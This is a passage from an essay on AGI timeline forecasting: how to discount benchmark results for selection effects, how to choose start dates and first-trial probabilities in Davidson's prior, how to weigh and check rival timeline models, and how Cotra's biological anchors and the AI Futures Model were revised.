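Some of this gap is expected. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Benchmark designers tend to leave this messiness out because they need tasks with a clear result.

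Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, because if real-work horizons doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons have, agents would make up a 33-fold gap in about 20 months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides a rough check on the growth. The upper half of this table gives the company's estimates of agents' success. The lower half comes from drawing a METR-style curve through those two points, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range.

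| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon barely moved. So Naam's claim about slow growth depends on choosing 80%, at least in this rough calculation. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they come from extrapolating the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data.

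There is a good argument for the higher standard. Marcus calls 50% a low bar, and a company can't leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad requests. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this.

Even the level at 50% supports Naam's main point. The longest benchmark horizon in the spring of 2026 was roughly 17 hours, about 20 times the 51 minutes that OpenAI's March figures imply. (The comparison is loose, since the longest horizon belonged to another company's model.)

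Records of real work are also subject to selection, because researchers decide which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two kinds and then shifted to 70% monitoring, overall success would rise from 52% to 63% even if the model stayed the same.

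Researchers' choices about which tasks to give an agent could also hide progress. A researcher who comes to trust an agent may start giving it harder tasks of the same length, and the agent's success rate may then stay flat even as the agent improves.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated benchmark trends to very short timelines. The chart weakens that extrapolation, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off, because in the same records, success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI is more cautious than either extrapolation. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it expected overall research progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work because research has many other bottlenecks.

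### Filters that hide progress

Once GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, later models could gain at most 2.4 points there, however good they were at mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. If the proof holds up, it is far more important than those 2.4 points, and a forecaster who watched only test scores would have missed it.

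Companies also have models that they haven't released. OpenAI's perplexity figures include an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2. Public benchmark scores therefore reflect the state of AI some months ago, and the delay grows when a company postpones a release. A forecaster might mistake a longer delay for a slowdown in progress.

Selective attention is harder to correct for. When models learn to do something, critics turn to whatever models still can't do. Models will fail at something until AGI arrives, so finding an embarrassing failure in 2026 is about as likely if AGI is five years away as if it is fifty, which makes the Bayes factor close to 1. It is more informative to ask whether models can now do what critics said two years ago they couldn't. Patel, for example, gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, which is specific enough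 to check.

### A procedure for discounting

Nobody knows the exact strength of these filters, but a forecaster can reduce their effect with a few habits.

1. **Choose the measures beforehand.** Write down the test, the set-up, the rule for cheating and the date on which to look. A result on this list needs no discount for having made the news. Christiano's olympiad forecast met most of these conditions, and his factor of two came from a 12.8% chance of gold if transformative AI was near and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. Suppose instead that he had named no contest and waited for impressive news, with a 10% chance that something equally striking would have turned up anyway. The two probabilities would be 21.5% and 15.8%, and the factor would fall to about 1.4.

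2. **Give related results one factor between them.** Five coding records from the same model mostly reflect the same training, so they count as one result, like the written tests in the 2022 tournament. Results from another company's model deserve a separate factor only so far as the models differ.

3. **Prefer measures of real work, with the mix of tasks held constant.** A forecaster could give fixed weights to OpenAI's categories, such as analysis (58% success between August and October) and building research infrastructure (43%), figures that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Then a shift towards easier categories wouldn't count as progress, although a shift towards easier tasks within a category still would. Real use can also reveal losses that tests miss. Zvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent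 than before but worse in many practical ways, and kept using mainly Claude Opus 5.5.

4. **Count missing results.** If a company has published a success rate every few months and then stops, the next figure may have been disappointing. It may also have been good enough to keep from competitors, as with Anthropic's redactions. The factor should be small unless there is some reason to prefer one explanation.

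5. **Discount bad news by the same method.** A forecaster who treats a record score as publicity should also ask how a story about an AI failure came to their attention. Naam's figures were available only because OpenAI and Google chose to release them, and he chose the 80% standard at which OpenAI's growth looks slowest.

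## Deciding whether deep learning began a new regime

Davidson counts every year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI. But for most of that time, researchers had computers far weaker than a modern phone, and many wrote rules by hand. A forecaster who thinks those years are poor evidence about today's AI can start the count later.

Davidson defines the regime start-time as a date before which failure is very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Similarly, if someone spends an hour looking for a key in a dark cellar and then finds a torch, the hour in the dark is only weak evidence that the key isn't there, so they should more or less start again.

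Davidson's late start-time is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain's first became affordable. Another candidate is 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers began moving to *deep learning*, which means training neural networks with many layers.

The case for 2000 is based on the computing power available to researchers. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, researchers in 1970 were bound to fail, however easy the rest of the problem was. Even the person isolated since 1956 could make this argument, given only the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs.

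A change of method could also justify a restart, since the failures of hand-written rules don't count as failures of neural networks. But researchers had been building neural networks since the 1950s, and those of 2012 succeeded largely because they had more data and faster chips. The change of method is therefore hard to separate from the change in inputs.

Many people would choose 2012 because results started coming faster then. That may be a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but the isolated person doesn't have this evidence about progress.

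### Davidson's late-start figures

Davidson found that a late start matters most when the first-trial probability is high. The figures below are the chances of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/100 per calendar year and fast growth in researchers and computing power.

| What counts as a trial | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 9% | 12% |
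| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 22% | 28% |

The late start has a large effect on the researcher-year figure because the field has grown fast. If researcher-years grow by 16% a year, as Davidson assumed here, each year contains about 3.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 226 typical years of failure, and starting in 2000 leaves only 70. With the central first-trial probability of 1/300 and slower growth, the late start raises the estimate only from 8% to 10%.

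These figures also shrink as the deadline approaches. By the end of 2026, the calendar-year figure falls from 12% to 7% and, if growth has been steady, the researcher-year figure falls from 25% to 16%.

A sceptic could instead start the count much earlier, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then is a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson thinks this gives ancient years too much weight, because they contained far less technological progress than modern ones. When Davidson weighted each year by the progress made in it, the years before 1956 added up to only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this gave a 3.1% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start.

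### Restarting the count in 2012

With a 2012 start, there will have been 14 failures by the end of 2026. The update rule gives a chance of 1/(300 + 14) for the next year if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and the fractions cancel as before. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

10/(300 + 14 + 9) = 10/323 = 3.1%

The last column of this table shows the largest effect any restart could have, because it excludes every failure up to the end of 2026.

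| First-trial probability | 1956 start | 2000 start | 2012 start | No failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| 1/20 | 10% | 18% | 23% | 34% |

At 1/300, the choice of date hardly matters. For someone who expected AGI to take centuries, 70 years of failure barely lowered their estimate, so leaving those years out hardly raises it. The restart makes a big difference only in the bottom row, where the forecaster started out optimistic and the failures since 1956 had lowered their estimate considerably.

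A forecaster who can't decide between two start dates can use a hyperprior, a set of weights over rival priors. Suppose they start with equal weights on 1956 and 2012 and a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 was 59% on the 1956 count and 88% on the 2012 count, so the weights become 40% and 60%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 7%.

Past failures to develop AGI favour the later start date, and they would favour an even later one more strongly. A regime that began yesterday fits the record perfectly, since it gives no chance of AGI before then. The initial weights therefore need support beyond how well each date fits that record. In the central estimate, Davidson put 15% on a start in 2000 and 85% on 1956.

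### Where a first-trial probability of 1/20 comes from

Davidson thought a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be hard to justify. One objection to 1/20 is that it makes the lack of AGI too surprising. If someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise used 1/20, the failure to develop AGI by 2020 would have raised their probability that it is impossible to 52%. Davidson considered that an implausibly large change.

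A 2012 start weakens this objection. With the same 20%, the 14 failures up to the end of 2026 raise the probability that AGI is impossible to only 30%. So a late start makes a high first-trial probability easier to defend, but gives no reason to adopt one.

With a first-trial probability of 1/20, a forecaster in 2012 would have given AGI a 42% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. Few people would have given odds that high in 2012 on the basis of reference classes. Someone who picks 1/20 today is probably influenced by what language models have done since.

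Raising the first-trial probability because of deep learning is an update on progress, even though the forecaster enters it as a starting assumption. With a 2012 start, raising it from 1/300 to 1/20 moves the chance of AGI by 2036 from 3.1% to 23%, which multiplies the odds by about 9.5. The forecaster in effect applies a Bayes factor of 9.5 without having to say which evidence it represents or how likely that evidence was if AGI is far off. If they then multiply by another factor for GPT-6 Astra's scores, they count some of the same progress twice.

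A forecaster with a better reference class could raise the first-trial probability without looking at results. For instance, they might find that fields usually reach their main goal within a few decades of getting a crucial instrument. The higher number would then belong in the prior, and they could still update on the evidence of progress.

### Spreading probability over computing power

A forecaster can ask how much computing power AGI requires instead of restarting a count of years. Because the answer is uncertain by many factors of ten, they then give each factor of ten the same probability, which is called a log-uniform distribution.

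Davidson worked out one version, which runs from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The lower figure is enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, which Davidson took as the least that developers would need to test an AGI. The upper figure is Cotra's estimate of the computation in the nervous systems of all animals during evolution. As of 2020, this version gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 29% if it reached $100 billion. Davidson didn't literally believe the biological assumptions and acknowledged that they depart from the spirit of an outside-view report.

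The usual update rule doesn't work well with an upper limit because its distribution has a long tail. To put 90% of the probability below some limit, a forecaster has to put most of it near the start. Davidson gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. With one virtual success and a trial for each factor of ten, they would have to give AGI a better than even chance by 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 used.

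With a log-uniform distribution, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast computing power grows that year. Suppose the largest training run has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3 and uses about 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. On Davidson's range, 14 factors of ten remain, each with a probability of about 7%. Fourfold growth covers 0.6 of a factor of ten, so each year adds about 4.3 percentage points to the probability of AGI.

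That growth can't last. Even if computing gets 100 times cheaper every 16 years, as Davidson assumed, the largest training run would cost about $270 billion in 2030 and more than the world produces in a year by 2036.

If budgets stop rising at the end of 2030 and only cheaper hardware adds computing power after that, growth in computing power falls to 0.125 orders of magnitude a year, and the chance of AGI falls to 0.9 percentage points a year.

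| Growth of the largest training run | AGI in 2027–2030 | AGI in 2031–2036 | Total by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 17% | 26% | 43% |
| Fourfold until 2030, then cheaper hardware only | 17% | 5% | 23% |
| Cheaper hardware only, from 2027 | 4% | 5% | 9% |

In the middle row, AGI is as likely to arrive in the four fast years as in the 19 slow years that follow. If it hasn't arrived by 2030 in this scenario, the forecaster should expect it much later, mainly because trials have become rarer.

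Developers can scale up training runs quickly for a few years by buying more of the available chips. After that, they need the semiconductor industry itself to grow faster, which money alone probably can't achieve. *AI Timelines* attributes part of a disagreement between Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo to whether transformative AI will come before this quick scaling ends. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that it would. Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards, which spread her forecast over many more years.

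On the log-uniform calculation, Cotra is right unless AGI is already close. To get even odds of AGI in the four fast years, a forecaster must believe that fewer than five factors of ten remain. Davidson's range leaves 14, so the forecaster would need an inside-view reason to lower the upper limit that far.

Computing power isn't the only thing that improves, however. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Cotra converted better algorithms into an equivalent increase in training computation, and called the total "effective compute". If algorithms are worth another threefold increase a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year before 2030 and fourfold afterwards. The yearly chance of AGI would then fall by less than half in 2031, rather than by four-fifths. (This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed. They might not, because researchers need computing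 power for their experiments.)

METR looked for such limits when it reviewed Anthropic's research in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold progress back much in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the review. The conclusion also covers only those 12 months, which end well before 2030.

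### Has the trend already changed?

Deep learning may also have changed regime partway through. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If five points roughly equal one doubling of the METR time horizon, the doubling time fell from seven and a half months to four.

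The most popular explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, but the dates don't fit it well.

| Measure | Date of the break | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | February or March 2024 | Faster trend | *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* |
| Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 90% faster | Epoch AI |
| Capabilities Index, by type of model | September 2024 | 14 points a year for reasoning models, 6 for others | Epoch AI |
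| Time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster | Epoch AI |

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a break in February or March of that year comes about half a year before its supposed cause. Several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend. Two analyses of METR's time horizons date the break more than seven months apart, and the speed-up is 40% in one measure but 90% in the other.

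The spread arises partly because analysts have to choose what kind of break to look for. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes a method that assumes progress sped up on a single date, and warns that real accelerations may be more gradual. If progress sped up gradually over 2024, the method would still return one date, and small changes in the data could move it by months. The index is also very uncertain before 2023, which makes the earlier, slower rate hard to measure.

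Choosing the date after seeing the data makes a break look better supported than it is. Suppose a forecaster names a date in advance. If progress really sped up then, there is a 90% chance that the data will show it, and if progress was steady, there is a 5% chance that noise will look like a speed-up. Finding one gives a Bayes factor of 18. Now suppose they try ten dates and report the best. If the dates were independent, steady progress would produce at least one apparent speed-up 40% of the time, so the factor could be no higher than 2.5. (Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real loss is smaller.)

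Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by testing predictions. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and measured how well each predicted the capabilities of models released in the next six months. Then they added one more data point and repeated the test. They also checked that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster.

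Three of the four measures showed a speed-up: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For these, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. There was a jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted WeirdML results best, although the data included only about a year of models from before the change.

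This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence about what comes next, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, and those curves give very different forecasts for 2030.

A shorter doubling time doesn't always reflect new progress either. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives three reasons why Kokotajlo cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. New models had kept to the fast trend, METR had revised its set of tasks in a way that made the measured trend steeper, and the two forecasters had re-examined the existing data. Only the new models were new evidence about AI. The change still matters for a forecast, because a horizon of 17 hours in April 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a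 year of full-time work, in August 2028 with a four-month doubling time and in June 2029 with a 5.5-month one.

METR found faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025, which would be another break. It estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

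The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so nearly all of it falls after the break that Epoch AI found in April 2024. If both findings are right and apply to the same models, the rate of progress has nearly doubled twice in two years. A forecaster who assumed that a new regime began at every such break would never have more than a few models to learn from.

The Anthropic result also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in speed, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. Whether progress jumped once or sped up matters for forecasts. On an index that rises by 15 points a year, a single jump of 7.5 points puts AI permanently half a year ahead of the old trend,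 while a doubled slope puts it two years ahead after two years, and the lead keeps growing.

A total's growth rate can also rise when the growth rates of its parts don't. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the overall rate rose towards Anthropic's. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue.

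None of these breaks is a good reason to restart the count of failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count in 2024 would give a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, practically the same as starting in 2012. A faster trend belongs in the Bayes factor for progress, or in an estimate of how quickly researchers complete the remaining stages.

### Earlier AI booms

People have announced a new era in AI before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, but the market collapsed within a decade. A forecaster in either period could have argued that the earlier failures no longer counted.

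Suppose such a forecaster had restarted the count in 1956, 1980 and 2012, with a first-trial probability of 1/20 each time. They would have given the three periods 44%, 37% and 58% chances of passing without AGI, or about 9% for all three. Someone who used 1/300 and never restarted would have given the same record an 81% chance, so the record favours the second forecaster by a factor of more than eight. Restarting at 1/300 each time would have lowered the 81% only to 80%, which suggests that the mistake in past booms was choosing too high a first-trial probability when restarting.

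A defender of the 2012 start can reply that they would use 1/20 only for deep learning. They then need a reason that would not have seemed equally good in 1980. People said of expert systems, too, that the new method worked where the old one had failed. Affordable computing power on the scale of the brain is a better reason, because nobody had it in 1980, but it supports a start around 2000 and is not a reason to use 1/20.

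The forecaster could also treat each boom as one trial. If they had initially given a boom a one-in-four chance of ending in AGI, the same update rule would lower this to one in six after two failures. That is still high enough that two failed booms don't justify dismissing the third. But the one-in-four is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

The best reply is that the earlier booms, which failed in the 1960s and 1980s, were a small part of the total research effort. If researcher-years have grown by 11% a year, as in Davidson's central estimate, about 77% of all the AI research done by the end of 2026 came after 2012. But Davidson counts percentage increases in research, so the 14 years from 2013 to 2026 contain only a fifth of the trials since 1956. Davidson rejected counting each researcher-year equally because, in a growing field, that concentrates the probability of AGI around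 one particular period, and someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of AGI has no grounds for doing so.

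## Deciding when surprise should discard a timeline model

A forecaster who moves the start of the count from 1956 to 2012 is still using Davidson's model, with a different input. Some surprises call for changing the model itself.

Suppose a man at a bus stop thinks a bus comes every 10 to 20 minutes. After 18 minutes without one, he concludes the gap is probably close to 20, which is an update within his model. After 25 minutes, he starts to think it's a public holiday and the Sunday timetable applies, so he shifts weight from one model to another. After two hours, he should suspect that no timetable applies, perhaps because the road is closed, and reject all his timetable models.

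### Shifting weight between rival rules

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain how to update a hyperprior. God flips a coin. If it lands heads, each press of the button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average, 40.5%. You press once and hear nothing. Silence had a 20% chance after heads and a 99% chance after tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

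Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose Alex gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the button pops half the time and that it never pops, and he never changes those weights. He gives each of the first three presses a 25% chance of a pop, which makes at least one pop 58% likely. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button can't pop at all, so the chance of at least one pop can't be more than 50%.

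To see the effect on AGI forecasts, Davidson paired several other rules with the calendar-year rule, which had a first-trial probability of 1/300. Each rule in a pair started with a weight of 50%, and Davidson then updated the weights on the lack of AGI by 2020. The rows for computing power assume aggressive spending.

| Second rule in the pair | Its weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
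|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, central inputs | 44% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Computing power, central inputs | 43% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Computing power, aggressive inputs | 23% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Computing power, with evolution as the yardstick | 55% | 13% | 14% |

The aggressive rule equates one doubling of researcher-years with one doubling of computing power, while the central rule equates it with five. The aggressive rule therefore implied a 50% chance of AGI within about 5.5 tenfold increases in computing power, and developers had gone through nearly 18 by GPT-3. It implied roughly a 75% chance of AGI by 2020, so its weight fell to 23% when AGI had not arrived by then.

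Updating in this way on the fact that AGI has not arrived penalises the rules that gave the highest probability to early AGI. As with a late start date, a rule is not penalised if it gave AGI essentially no chance before 2020, which is why the weight on the evolution rule rose to 55%.

The pattern continues after 2020. If computing power has grown as the aggressive rule assumes, the weight on that rule falls from 23% to about 22% by the end of 2026. The hyperprior moves slightly away from the rule that gives computing power the most importance, even though many people would say that larger training runs are the main reason AI improved so much in those years.

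This hyperprior updates only on AGI not having arrived, so each further year without AGI also raises any weight on AGI being impossible, whatever AI systems learn to do that year.

### When every model in the set is wrong

A model's weight measures only how credible it is relative to the other models. Suppose a forecaster trusts two models equally, then sees a result that one had given a 1% chance and the other a 0.1% chance. The weight on the better model rises from 50% to 91%. Both models had considered the result very unlikely, but someone who looked only at the weights would think the evidence strongly supported the better one.

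The weights on a set of timeline models can't show that all the models are bad, because they must add up to 100%. Epoch AI scaled the weights this way when it asked its staff how much they trusted five timeline models. A respondent who distrusted all five could express only which one they distrusted least.

One remedy is a *predictive check*. The forecaster writes down the range of results a model predicts and later notes where the actual result falls in that range. If the model is sound, about one result in ten should land above its 90th percentile, and about one in ten below its 10th. If most results land near the same end, the model is biased, even if it predicts better than every other model.

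A single miss is weak evidence against a timeline model. A sound model that makes 20 independent predictions has a 64% chance that at least one result falls outside its 95% interval, but only about a 1 in 400 chance that five or more do. The results that timeline models predict are usually far from independent, so even five misses may be only as much evidence as one or two independent misses.

The other remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the models is right. Suppose the forecaster had given 45% to each of the two models above and 10% to "something else", and thought such a result had a 20% chance under "something else". The result would raise the reserve from 10% to 80%. An unremarkable result, to which the two models had given chances of 40% and 30%, would shrink it to 6%.

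The 20% is the weak point because nobody can calculate how likely a result is under a model nobody has described. The forecaster has to choose the number before the result comes in. They also have to decide what the alternative implies about AGI dates, which should usually be a very wide spread that includes some early dates. So a predictive check is better for detecting that something is wrong, while a reserve is better for preventing overconfidence until then.

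### Silent models and refuted models

Passing a predictive check is weak evidence for a model that was very unlikely to fail it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year model gave a 98% chance of no AGI from 2021 to 2026. That prediction has held so far, but almost any forecaster would have made the same one.

Benchmark scores can't refute this model, because a model is refuted only when one of its predictions turns out to be wrong, and this one assigns no probabilities to benchmark scores.

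An insurer's life table might give a 60-year-old woman a 1% chance of dying within a year. If her doctor finds advanced cancer, the table is still correct about 60-year-old women in general, but she would be foolish to plan around the 1%. Similarly, impressive AI systems may give a forecaster in 2026 good reason not to rely on Davidson's prior alone, even though they don't show that 1/300 was a bad reading of the reference classes.

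Davidson similarly distinguishes between whether the model applies and whether it is useful. A prior over the release date of the next iPhone would be pointless if Apple had already announced the date. Davidson suggests that going straight to an overall judgment may be more practical when the evidence a prior leaves out is reliable and informative enough.

A timeline model that makes no predictions about intermediate progress can be kept despite such progress only if the forecaster treats the model, as Davidson does, as a convenient way to spread probability over dates. A forecaster who believes that the chance of AGI really is the same in every trial is making a claim about the world, and clear progress through the necessary stages would be evidence against that claim.

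Forecasters can also test the prior without waiting for AGI. Davidson lists one such test as possible future research: collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, and check how well the method would have predicted them. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the method gives a goal a 21% chance of success within 80 years, so from a list of 50 ambitious goals it would predict that people had reached 10 or 11 by 2000. If they had reached 30, the method would be too pessimistic about goals of that kind, regardless of GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath.

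### Biological anchors and its one bad input

Cotra's biological anchors model makes predictions about its own inputs, so a few years of data can show where it went wrong. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using several biological yardsticks. Epoch AI lists the computation in a brain over a human lifetime, the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain, and the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. For yardsticks based on a model's size, the estimate also depends on how much thinking each training example requires. The results run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP.
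2. Combine the yardsticks in a weighted average.
3. Forecast when a developer could afford that much computation, given rising budgets, falling prices and better algorithms.

Critics mostly attacked the first step. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, instead finds the main error in the third. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the model's assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's later estimates. (Cotra's figure for computing power below is her total divided by her figure for algorithms.)

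| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She left out the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the gap in the first row. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error. Over six years, the two totals differ by a factor of nearly 700.

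Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implies a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She lowered that rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate can vary by a factor of ten and is much lower for easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. The study therefore underestimated progress in leading AI systems, and Cotra's adjustment made the error worse. Even without the adjustment, her total would have been only about 4.7-fold a year.

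Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The critic Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses. He was thinking mainly of hardware prices, which turned out to matter less.

Crox then put the newer growth rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Surprisingly, the forecast hardly changes if one drops every yardstick except a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days.

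It seems better to repair this model than to discard it. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that it treats quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values when they should be distributions. If the model gives threefold growth zero probability, no amount of data can raise that probability, so someone has to change the number by hand. Fixed values also made the model's range of dates too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving by the date the typical forecaster expected as of February 2026.

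Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a different one before then. He was in effect asking forecasters to reserve some probability for an alternative approach. Astral Codex Ten notes that no replacement has appeared and that the existing approach moved faster instead. Still, forecasters who had reserved weight for an alternative would have moved their forecasts earlier, which was the right direction.

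The repaired date of 2030 also deserves some suspicion. It agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the date is untested. A sense of which dates were respectable may have influenced the original inputs. If Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have chosen more demanding values for other inputs and still ended up near 2050. In that case, correcting only the input that turned out too low would make the forecast too early.

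### Why the AI Futures Model changed its anchors

The AI Futures Model forecasts several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, the AI Futures Model works in effective compute, so it needs an *anchor*, a measurable trend that indicates how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

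Until August 2026, the anchor was METR's time horizon. The 80% horizon had grown at almost exactly the pace the model predicted, so the anchor had not failed a predictive check. The problem, as Lifland and colleagues explain, was that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Even a correct forecast of every future time horizon would therefore not determine a date. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

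They added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

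| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The last row shows the new anchor's advantage, which is that uncertainty about the finishing line moves the date by only a few months. Its weakness, in the second and third rows, is that uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a METR study that probably understates uplift, while 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's employees. By October employees were reporting speed-ups of up to 12 times, according to Infobae, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company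 faster by the same factor.

For the revenue anchor, the team fitted a curve on which revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the anchors all feed into the same model of effective compute and one person chose the inputs for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

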